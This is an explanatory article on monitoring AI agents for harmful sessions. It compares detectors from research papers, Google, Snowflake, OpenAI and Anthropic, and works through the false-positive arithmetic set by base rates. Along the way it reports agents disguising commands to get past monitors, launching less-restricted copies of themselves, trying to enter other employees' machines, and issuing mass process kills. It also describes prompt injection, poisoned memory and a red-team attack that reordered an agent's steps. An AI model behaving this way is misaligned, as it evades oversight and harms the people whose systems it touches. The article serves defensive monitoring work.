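Most of the gain in recall came from sessions that followed familiar paths but had the wrong content. GPT-OSS caught 13 of those 150 sessions alone and 130 with the rules. However, precision fell with four of the five models. The published scores are consistent with a test of 300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions, which would put the false positive rate at about 7% with DeepSeek and 22% with Gemma. The method depends heavily on which model compares the conditions.

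The levels matter more than the rules. Without the levels, the clinic detector's F1 score fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS. In one such case, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single muddled rule. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high.

The researchers also ran a red-team exercise, a set of attacks by a company's own testers, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The detector caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one sequence, hidden instructions made the agent write its report before running the verification that the report was supposed to include. All the usual stages were present, so the attack could be detected only from their order. The researchers report no false positive rate for this exercise.

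TraceAegis never drops a learned relationship between tools, so it keeps accepting a harmful sequence from its training sessions until somebody removes the sequence and rebuilds the structure.

### Finding the step that went wrong

If an alert on a 200-step session doesn't locate the fault, a reviewer may have to read all 200 steps. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to give both a verdict on the session and the number of the first faulty step. They want the agent to return to the step before the fault and try again from there, instead of restarting the whole task. This works for a draft or a calculation, but it cannot undo a sent email or, in many cases, a payment.

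A model can learn to identify faults in a session only from examples in which somebody has marked them, and those are scarce. Liu and colleagues made their own from successful recordings of agents doing mathematics, reasoning, coding, web browsing and tasks in simulated physical environments. They chose a step in each recording, usually in the middle, and introduced a fault there. Another language model then wrote the rest of the session as it might have continued after the fault. Because the researchers had chosen where to introduce the fault, they didn't need to label the sessions by hand. This produced 31,742 faulty sessions, each paired with its original. When people reviewed 500 samples, they agreed with the automatic label on the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and on its location in 94.5%.

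The faults were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers: errors in reasoning or execution, wasted steps such as loops, and continuing when the task was finished or impossible. None was an attack, so TrajAD, a classifier trained on labelled faults, detects incompetence. It has no baseline of normal behaviour for any particular agent.

On sessions held back from training, the model reached 82% recall and 83% precision, compared with 69% recall before training. It improved much more at locating faults, naming the right step and giving a matching description of the fault in 54% of cases, up from 6%. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score as high as about 72% on the step number alone, often by guessing a likely position without finding the fault.

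Liu and colleagues also trained a version without any of the simulated physical tasks, then tested it on them. Its F1 score for detection was 83.1%, against 83.8% for the version that had seen those tasks, but its score for locating where the session went wrong was 38%, against 53%. Apparently the model had learned some general signs that a session has gone wrong, but finding the exact place depended more on knowing the kind of task.

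They conclude that general-purpose models fail at locating errors regardless of size. Their evidence is weak because the largest model they compared had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the strongest models available in 2026 may do much better. They did show that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to locate errors, which matters to an operator who wants to check every session cheaply.

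### Rebuilding the record of a run

Some faults spread between agents. In a travel-planning group, one agent may invent a hotel, a second may build the itinerary around it, and a third may write up that itinerary without adding any mistake. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the log of the whole group.

They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the *n* numbers in the original log and their rebuilt versions:

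error = (1/*n*) Σ (*x* − *x*′)²

An autoencoder trained only on harmless runs should rebuild similar runs well and unfamiliar ones badly. LumiMAS trains one autoencoder on measurements of each agent's work, such as its running time, the number of tools it used and the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) it used. A second processes numerical representations of the text that the agents produced. Both process the log in order. A third combines the compressed codes from the first two, so it can detect a mismatch between what the agents wrote and how they behaved.

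For each application, the researchers simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs and tested on 200 logs, half of which contained a failure. The failures included invented facts, biased answers, prompt injections and poisoned memory, where an attacker plants false material in a database that the agents consult. They compared the combined detector with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which judged the same logs.

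| Failure | Combined detector: recall | Combined detector: false positive rate | GPT-4o judge: recall | GPT-4o judge: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Injection in the user's prompt | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Injection through a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned memory | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

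The web-page attack lured an agent into following one link after another, which showed up clearly in the measurements. Poisoned memory changed what the agents wrote but had little effect on how long they took. The combined detector flagged harmless runs slightly more often than poisoned ones, so it did worse than chance on that failure. The text-only autoencoder did better, with a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 28%. Adding evidence to a detector can make it worse if that evidence is mostly noise for the failure in question.

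Solomon and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on harmless runs, but set the threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set in which half the logs contained failures. An operator with no recorded failures cannot do that and would have to use something like a high percentile of the scores from harmless runs.

LumiMAS also passes each alert to a language model, which classifies the failure and can dismiss the alert as harmless. This cut the false positive rate by about 60% on average. But the model often mistook attacks for ordinary hallucinations. A reviewer who trusted that label might correct the text and never look for an attacker.

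### Screening everything, reading a little

Commercial products use the same combination on a larger scale, with a lightweight program to choose sessions and a language model to read them. Google unveiled one such service, Agent Anomaly Detection, in April 2026, and it was in private preview in September. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first flag outliers in the logs. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and writes a verdict with an explanation. A third layer can examine individual tool calls and their parameter history. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the service runs alongside another that looks for known malicious activity, such as connections to bad internet addresses.

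Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* follows one session through the system's layers. A user asks a company's agent to show the inventory 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy.

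The statistical layer flags the session because its calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model classifies the exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue, based on the large batches and steadily moving starting points. The resulting alert has the category "resource exhaustion", critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user, requiring authorisation for bulk access, and adding an alert for this kind of listing.

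A warehouse manager preparing for a stocktake might produce the same calls. The logs may not show whether the user was entitled to the whole catalogue, so Google's recommendation to check authorisation is sensible. The 95% is a confidence score, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. It is the system's own estimate, not a measured share of such alerts that proved correct or a probability of harm. Google's overview doesn't include a recall or false positive rate.

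The example also suits the design because the copying involved many repeated calls, which a statistical model detects. The statistical layer might not flag the single ordinary-looking refund to an attacker's account, and then the language model that could have recognised the problem would never read the session. A second stage that reads only flagged sessions can remove false positives, but it cannot catch what the first stage missed.

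Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis, has built a two-stage detector in which both stages assess content. Snowflake first removes access keys and user identities from the trajectories. A light model then screens every trajectory and discards those it classifies as harmless. A stronger reasoning model assesses the rest with additional context, such as the person's role and permissions in the organisation. Both stages return a decision, evidence, a short reason and a confidence score.

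In a three-week internal trial, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack the company's systems to test them. The detector initially found risky activity by every one of them, but raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. In another trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One alert was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled mapping a network before an attack.

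Neither trial measures recall. The first shows that context can suppress alerts on authorised work, but the company does not report planting any unauthorised attacks among those sessions. The result therefore cannot show whether the same context would suppress an alert on a tester who exceeded their authorisation. Three reasoning models independently reviewed every trace, including those the detector had passed, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This review could reveal missed cases, but only those that at least one model noticed, and Snowflake has not published its findings.

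Snowflake now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. A small team can handle that workload, but we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether the detector is very good or misses most incidents.

### Reading every session at OpenAI

Sending every session to a strong model avoids the problem of a weak first stage. In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was doing this for 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic; the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then among the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. More serious cases went to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

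The monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with behaviour nobody had reported. It found agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. After an automated process had asked one agent the time hundreds of times, the agent began to reply with messages that urged the user to delete files. OpenAI's researchers interpreted this as extreme confusion rather than a serious attempt at manipulation. A message count would have shown that the session was unusual, but somebody had to read the replies to find out what was wrong.

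OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or of an agent pursuing a hidden plan, but the monitor could have missed some. Matching employees' reports is a low standard, because employees report what they happen to notice, and an agent trying to hide would be harder to catch. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also share its blind spots or, in the worst case, decline to report it. OpenAI reduces that risk, but doesn't remove it, by running several monitors over each trajectory, including older models.

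A capable judge can also accept a bad action that has a plausible explanation. *Hodoscope* (2026) gives an example that Claude Opus 4.6, a strong Anthropic model, rated as non-suspicious. The Hodoscope tool therefore helps a person compare groups of agents instead of asking a model for a verdict. It breaks trajectories into actions, summarises each one without the details of the task, and places similar summaries near each other on a map, so the person can see which behaviours are much more common in one group than in another. An action that one model keeps taking and other models almost never take on the same tasks stands out, even when each instance looks reasonable. The method needs comparable groups, and a habit that all of them share would not stand out.

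The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 can pause a session, which the March one could not. After the long-running model's behaviour in the sandbox and scanner sessions, the company paused internal access and built this monitor to review the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who examines the session and may let the model continue if the alert was false.

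To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. A replay of this kind is not an exact repetition. Language models vary from run to run and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment perfectly, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" than before. OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity, and gave three examples:

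- The model started a second coding agent with fewer restrictions than the task required.
- After a resource disappeared, it explored other machines belonging to the same user and tried, without success, to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

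Two of these are low in severity at least partly because they failed. The last resembles the one confirmed incident in Snowflake's trial, where an agent did terminate a process for other people. A monitor that misses an attempt because it failed may well miss the same attempt when it succeeds. OpenAI would therefore have learned more by grading the missed actions on the effects they would have had if they had succeeded.

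OpenAI published no counts, recall or false positive rate for the replay. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it relied largely on the monitor being tested to detect any. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, so any improvement in the model's behaviour is not due to the monitor alone. The monitor's first version interrupted users more than necessary, and OpenAI was still tuning it in July.

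### Looking inside the model

All these detectors depend on what an agent does or writes. Other research looks at a model's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce as it processes an input, because an abnormal process may leave traces there even when the output looks normal. A known weakness of methods that search directly for unusual activations is that a model or an attacker can obfuscate the pattern. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure how far a set of trusted examples can account for the model's output, and treat the output as anomalous when they cannot. On image models with backdoors (hidden triggers that somebody planted during training), their method averaged 0.93 on a scale of defensive effectiveness across seven attacks and four data sets, against 0.83 for the next best. An image classifier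 with one planted trigger is much simpler than an agent working for hours, so this result is limited evidence about agents so far. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites work on agents in which probes (small classifiers that read activations) predicted eventual failure from the first round, substantially earlier than the agent's behaviour revealed it. The paper itself monitors only visible behaviour, and calls this line of work the sharpest challenge to its own approach. Probes require access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from a provider do not have.

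### What each kind of detector needs, and what it costs

| Kind of detector | What it has to see | What it needs beforehand | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow units and rules | Inputs, outputs and order of tool calls | Harmless sessions of the same workflow | Language model calls to compare conditions |
| Trained fault-finder | Reasoning, actions and results | Tens of thousands of labelled sessions | A small model, run every few steps |
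| Reconstruction error | Timings, token counts and text from every agent | About 2,000 harmless runs of the same application | A fraction of a second per log |
| Screening, then model review | Full logs, ideally with roles and permissions | A screening model or statistical baseline | A light pass on everything and a strong model on the rest |
| Strong model on every session | The whole trajectory, including reasoning | A description of what counts as misbehaviour | A strong model on all traffic |
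| Internal activations | The model's internal numbers | Trusted examples or labelled outcomes | Varies with the method |

Some operators cannot provide the data that content-reading methods need. Google's service requires logs of prompts and responses, but Salesforce's rule against reading customers' prompts would forbid using such logs. TraceAegis doesn't need prompts, but the tool inputs and outputs it reads can be just as sensitive, as they are in a clinic.

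Specialised detectors run much faster than judges built on language models. LumiMAS took an average of 0.057 seconds to score a log, while the fastest language-model judge took 8.4 seconds. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which also uses reconstruction error, reports 32 milliseconds per check and an F1 between 0.88 and 0.94 on synthetic tests, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds and an F1 of up to 0.95 for language-model judges. The two sets of timings differ because the tasks and models differ, but in both the specialised detector was at least 17 times faster. However, Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool can require retraining the detector, which for theirs takes only about 70 minutes on an ordinary processor.

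The GPT-4o judge in the LumiMAS tests read an average of about 4,000 tokens per log. At that length, judging Snowflake's 18,000 trajectories a day would mean reading about 73 million tokens daily. The LumiMAS logs came from small test applications, and a coding agent that works for hours produces far more tokens.

Checking a session while it is still running takes still more compute, because a monitor that judges the whole trajectory must take the earlier steps into account at every check. Suppose a session has 100 steps of 500 tokens each. Reading it once at the end takes 50,000 tokens. Rereading it from the beginning after every step takes about 2.5 million, since the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Storing the results of earlier readings can reduce the computation considerably. Checking after every tenth step takes 275,000 tokens, but nine more steps can then follow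 a harmful action before the next check.

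## Why are most alerts false when incidents are rare?

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, far below the false positive rates of TraceAegis and LumiMAS in their tests. Each day it flags 9 of the harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Reviewers therefore find a harmful session in 9 of about 1,009 alerts, a precision of 0.9%.

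Bayes' theorem gives this result for any detector. The probability that a session is harmful and also raises an alert can be written in two ways:

P(alert) × P(harmful | alert) = P(harmful) × P(alert | harmful)

Precision is P(harmful | alert), so dividing both sides by P(alert) isolates it. Alerts come from harmful and harmless sessions, so P(alert) is the sum of the two. With *π* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate:

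precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

For the fleet this is 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.00099999), or 0.9%. The calculation is simpler with odds, meaning the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. An alert multiplies the odds of harm by *R*/*F*, which is 900 here, so the odds rise from 1:99,999 to about 1:111. The alert is strong evidence of harm, but the session is still probably harmless.

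Better recall hardly helps. A detector that caught all 10 harmful sessions would have a precision of 1.0%. Reducing the false positive rate helps far more, as these figures for a recall of 90% show:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

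For half the alerts to be true, the detector can flag only about one in 111,000 harmless sessions. An operator could raise the threshold to reach that rate, but recall would normally fall below 90%.

### Axelsson's requirement

Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and published a fuller version the next year as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result without considering how rare the condition is. If a medical test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

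Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and users that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. The site faces two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms would be true. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be true. With a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

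Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is a detector's ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions. He then compared published test results with his required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and every anomaly detector's rate was at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close, including one that modelled the sequence of requests programs make to the operating system, but he doubted that their results would generalise.

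The requirement rests on assumptions that he acknowledged were subjective. He guessed the number of intrusions, and based his view of how many false alarms an operator would tolerate on studies of power stations and factories. He also treated each intrusion as a single event. A thief using a stolen account, or an agent that misbehaves for hours, might leave traces in many events, which would give the detector more chances and raise the effective base rate. Different assumptions can change the required false positive rate by a factor of ten or more, although the formula stays the same.

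### Have detectors come closer?

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the calculation with real traffic volumes. He used a 2011 figure for a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises about 442,000 false alerts an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on duty, or about 147,000 across four shifts. He estimated that the best false positive rates had fallen about tenfold in twenty years, while the volume of data had grown more than tenfold.

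Erbacher's total of false alerts is so large partly because he counts packets. One harmless download may contain thousands of packets, and an analyst could dismiss them together. Erbacher accepts that scoring whole connections is less of a problem and that filtering might remove most false alerts, but he objects that researchers assume this without testing it. He wants them to study their false positives as closely as they study the attacks they catch.

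A detector with excellent test results can still produce many false positives in live use. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained classifiers to recognise commands that use ordinary Windows programs for malicious purposes. In tests, their precision and recall averaged above 99%, and they caught all 83 malicious commands in a simulation. On a live stream of commands from many client machines, they produced far more false positives than Stamp expected. Stamp attributes this to the base rate, which is probably part of the explanation, but publishes no counts. The false positive rate itself may also have risen if the live commands differed from those in the test.

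Recent monitors of agents seem to have lower false positive rates than the detectors Erbacher reviewed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. If all of those alerts had been false, the false positive rate at that severity would have been at most about 0.01%. The actual rate was lower because many of the alerts came from deliberate internal attacks. Snowflake's trial on ordinary engineers produced two false alerts in about 12,000 trajectories, or 0.017%.

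At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the fleet's reviewers would have 100 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. But neither company has published its recall at these rates.

### Many checks in one session

The fleet's 0.1% is a rate per session. A detector that checks an agent after every action has many more opportunities to be wrong. If it makes *n* independent checks, each with a false positive rate *f*, the chance of at least one false alert in a harmless session is:

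1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If each session goes through 200 independent checks, each with a 0.1% false positive rate, a harmless session has an 18% chance of triggering at least one alert. The fleet would have about 181,000 harmless sessions with an alert every day. To keep the rate per session at 0.1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.0005%.

Real checks are rarely independent, because each one covers much of the same trajectory as the one before. If the same 1 session in 1,000 triggered every check and no other session triggered any, the false-positive rate per session would remain at 0.1%. Most detectors will fall between 0.1% and 18%, so operators need to measure the rate on whole sessions. Checking less often would reduce false positives but delay alerts.

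Claude Code is a coding agent. In its auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead, instead of asking the user each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff. At that rate, a harmless session with 200 independent checks would have a 55% chance of at least one action being blocked.

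Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.4% would also block something in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 independent checks, all on harmless actions. We would need to know how many of Gusto's blocks were correct to tell whether the classifier is useful.

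The system limits the disruption from these mistakes by letting the agent try another route after a block. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, the chance that three given harmless actions in a row would all be blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. An agent that keeps retrying nearly the same harmless command will reach the limit much more often than that.

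### Adding a second stage

The company could send the fleet's 1,009 daily alerts to a slower and more careful detector. Suppose the second detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | – |
| Alerts after the first stage | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Alerts after the second stage | 8.6 | 20 | 30% |

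On its own, a detector with a 2% false positive rate would raise 20,000 false alerts a day, which would make it useless. It works as a second stage because the first stage has already raised the base rate from 0.001% to 0.9%, but the combined recall falls to 85.5%.

This calculation assumes that the stages err independently, but a harmless session that the first detector flags is often more likely than others to be flagged by the second. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on recorded sessions that included hard negatives, which are harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. One detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the hard ones, and two others also flagged the hard ones more often. The harmless sessions that a first stage passes on therefore tend to be hard ones,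 which a second stage is also more likely to flag.

If the fleet's second stage confirmed 20% of the false alerts it received instead of 2%, 200 false alerts would remain and precision would fall to 4%. Shared errors on harmful sessions raise precision instead. If the second stage missed only sessions that the first had missed, it would confirm all 9 true alerts.

Auto mode uses two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged.

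| | False positive rate, 10,000 real actions | False negative rate, 52 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives but let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. Both stages read the same user messages and tool calls, so they share any gap in that evidence. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. A second stage with different evidence, such as a record of what the user is authorised to do, would be more likely to make different mistakes. Anthropic has not published results for its second stage alone, so we cannot calculate how much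 the two stages' errors overlap.

### Why a good ROC curve can hide poor precision

Researchers often summarise a detector with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so the curve and the area under it (AUROC) are the same whether attacks make up half of all sessions or one in a million.

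The fleet's detector has a recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If straight lines connect that point to the bottom left and top right corners of the ROC plot, the area under them is 0.95. That would look excellent in a paper, but 99% of the alerts are false. To reach a precision of 50%, the operator needs a false positive rate of at most 0.001%, and that part of the plot contributes almost nothing to the area.

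One detector from Abbasi and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.879. On its test set, which is about half attacks, its precision is about 80% at their chosen threshold. When attacks make up 2% of sessions, precision at the same threshold is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks make up 0.1%, precision is 0.4%. In 11 published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

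AlignmentCheck is a released prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal. On the same recorded sessions, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had similar recall with this prompt and similar AUROC (0.930 and 0.934), but Llama flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and Claude flagged 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 9.6% of Llama's alerts would be real attacks, compared with 32% of Claude's. The 32% is a rough estimate because the recordings included only 392 harmless sessions, of which Claude flagged about 15.

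A precision–recall curve shows the effect of false alerts because it plots precision. For Abbasi and colleagues' 0.879 detector, the area under this curve falls from 0.52 when attacks are 10% of sessions to 0.16 when they are 1%. Researchers still have to draw the curve for a realistic base rate, since a curve drawn from a balanced test set also makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

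Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a detector classifies correctly, is a worse measure than either curve. The fleet's detector is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate. Erbacher rejects accuracy for this reason, and also found papers that define "false alarm rate" in incompatible ways. Depending on the definition, the fleet detector's false alarm rate could be 0.1% (the share of harmless sessions flagged), 99.1% (the share of alerts that are false) or 10% (the share of harmful sessions missed).

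Tests can still help a buyer choose between detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates programs that look for faulty citations, points out that the base rate does not affect how tools rank by precision, because that order depends on the ratio of recall to false positive rate. The base rate does affect the precision itself. If 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of those GPT-5.1 flagged would be faulty, twice the rate among all citations.

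How demanding a test is also depends on the base rate it assumes. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful. It requires a false negative rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%, and no monitor tested met both requirements. A monitor that only just met both would have a false positive rate of about 2.8%, or 28,000 false alerts a day in the fleet.

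Pendleton and colleagues describe a measure that accounts for the base rate. It is the fraction by which a detector's output reduces the uncertainty about whether a case is harmful. For the fleet, it is about 47%. Most of the alerts are false, but finding 9 harmful sessions among 1,009 flagged ones is much easier than finding 10 among a million.

### Two rules for setting the threshold

Acting on every alert is expensive when most are false, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes. An operator can choose a threshold between these extremes by comparing costs. Let *C*_FP be the cost of reviewing a harmless session, *C*_FN the cost of missing a harmful one and *p* the probability that a particular session is harmful. Raising an alert wastes (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP on average, and staying silent loses *p* × *C*_FN. An alert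 is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

The other approach is to rank sessions by score and raise alerts on as many as the reviewers can read. Suppose the fleet's scores divide the day's sessions like this:

| Score | Sessions | Harmful sessions | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 96 | 5 | 5.2% |
| High | 913 | 4 | 0.44% |
| Medium | 9,000 | 0.9 on average | 0.01% |
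| Low | 989,991 | 0.1 on average | 0.00001% |

If a review costs $10 and a missed incident costs $20,000, the limit under the cost rule is 0.05%, so the company should raise alerts on the top two groups, 1,009 sessions in all. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, a reviewer can read 96 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 11 reviewers. If it has only one, it would raise alerts on only the first group under the capacity rule, and 4 more harmful sessions would go unread than under the cost rule. Reading the second group would cost about $9,000 and avoid $80,000 in losses, if review prevents the damage.

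The rules can also conflict in the other direction. Fifty reviewers could read 4,800 alerts, but almost 3,800 would come from the medium group. Reading the medium-group alerts would cost about $38,000 and avoid less than $8,000 in losses.

The cost rule depends on numbers that few companies know. If a missed incident cost $2 million instead of $20,000, the limit would fall to 0.0005% and the medium group would also qualify, bringing the total to 10,009 alerts a day. The rule also requires the score to be a true probability of harm, which most anomaly scores are not. And the cost of a false positive may rise above $10, because reviewers who see too many of them can become less attentive to other alerts.

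The capacity rule needs only a ranking and a headcount, and it suggests comparing detectors by how many harmful cases each finds for the same amount of reading. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) made this comparison for agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. With the same budget for human review, simple text classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge.

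A second stage can bring the two rules closer together. With the second stage described earlier, one reviewer could read the fleet's remaining 29 alerts in under two and a half hours and find 8.6 harmful sessions on an average day, compared with 5 from reading the first detector's top 96. The two stages' errors do not have to be completely independent, because one reviewer could still read every remaining alert if the second stage confirmed almost 9% of the false ones instead of 2%.

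## Why does harmless agent work trigger alerts, and what do false positives do to reviewers?

The calculations for the fleet took the false positive rate as given. In practice, the rate depends partly on how much ordinary agent work looks like an attack, and coding agents do many of the things that intruders do. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes alerts that coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor triggered during one week in June 2026 on Windows computers belonging to the security company's customers.

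Some of the company's rules block an action, and others only record it. Of the blocking alerts, counted by machine, 56.2% concerned access to credentials such as passwords, and 28.8% concerned suspicious commands or programs being run. Among the record-only alerts, the largest groups were evasion of defences (38.5%) and "command and control" (34.0%), which covers traffic between an intruder and a machine they have taken over. Agents trigger these alerts because they open network connections, start other programs and write commands in forms that attackers also use.

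| What the agent did | What the rule looks for | What Sophos made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code used a browser-automation add-on that decrypted the browser's login data | Password theft | Almost certainly harmless, but the rule was right to block it |
| Claude closed the browser, ran a script that read its stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows | Password theft | Enough on its own to bring in an analyst |
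| Agents wrote commands with unusual text formatting | Attackers disguising their commands | Tightened the rule, which was over five years old |
| Cursor tried to put a script in the folder of programs that start with Windows | Malware that survives a restart | Could not tell what the script was for |

In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, but the security software blocked the Windows tool it was using. Over the next ten minutes Codex tried several variations, then switched to a different Windows tool, which the software also blocked. A change of method after a block used to be a good sign that a person was behind an attack, because a crude malicious script fails at the first block. Harmless agents now change methods routinely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, notes that agents are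 designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission.

The OpenAI model that altered a credential after a scanner blocked it was also trying another way. A count of blocked attempts doesn't show how the two agents differed, which was in what they were trying to reach and whether anyone had allowed it.

Sophos describes its data as a short first pass that needs further monitoring, and says the shift in what counts as normal is not yet large. Its percentages are shares of alerts, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from them without knowing how many agents triggered nothing. Sophos also did not establish that every alert was harmless, as the Cursor case shows.

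Some detection rules need tuning for known agents, but others should keep firing on harmless agent work because the activity is risky whoever starts it. An agent that decrypts browser passwords for a harmless purpose may still leave them in a log or send them to a model provider. If no harm follows, the alert counts as a false positive, so an operator who tuned the rules until no false positives remained would lose some useful alerts.

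### Programs that behave identically

Other false positives remain however well a detector is tuned. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They argue that every such agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. For one test, they wrote a script that kept a connection open to Anthropic's model service and ran commands on the machine. Its twin was the same script connected to a public index of Python packages.

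Write *β* for everything a detector can observe about a program's behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections. Write *ι* for its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If a detector computes its score *f* from behaviour alone, then for an agent *a* and its twin *b*:

*β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*), so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*)

Any threshold puts both on the same side. The detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

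The test used 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of them twins, and ran five times on one workstation. Two simple rules flagged programs that held an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. Both wrongly flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads (the three twins and an ordinary software installation). One caught only 9 of the 12 agents and the other only 10. Canale and Soulis' detector, which also checks which service a program connects to, flagged no harmless workload and found every agent in most runs.

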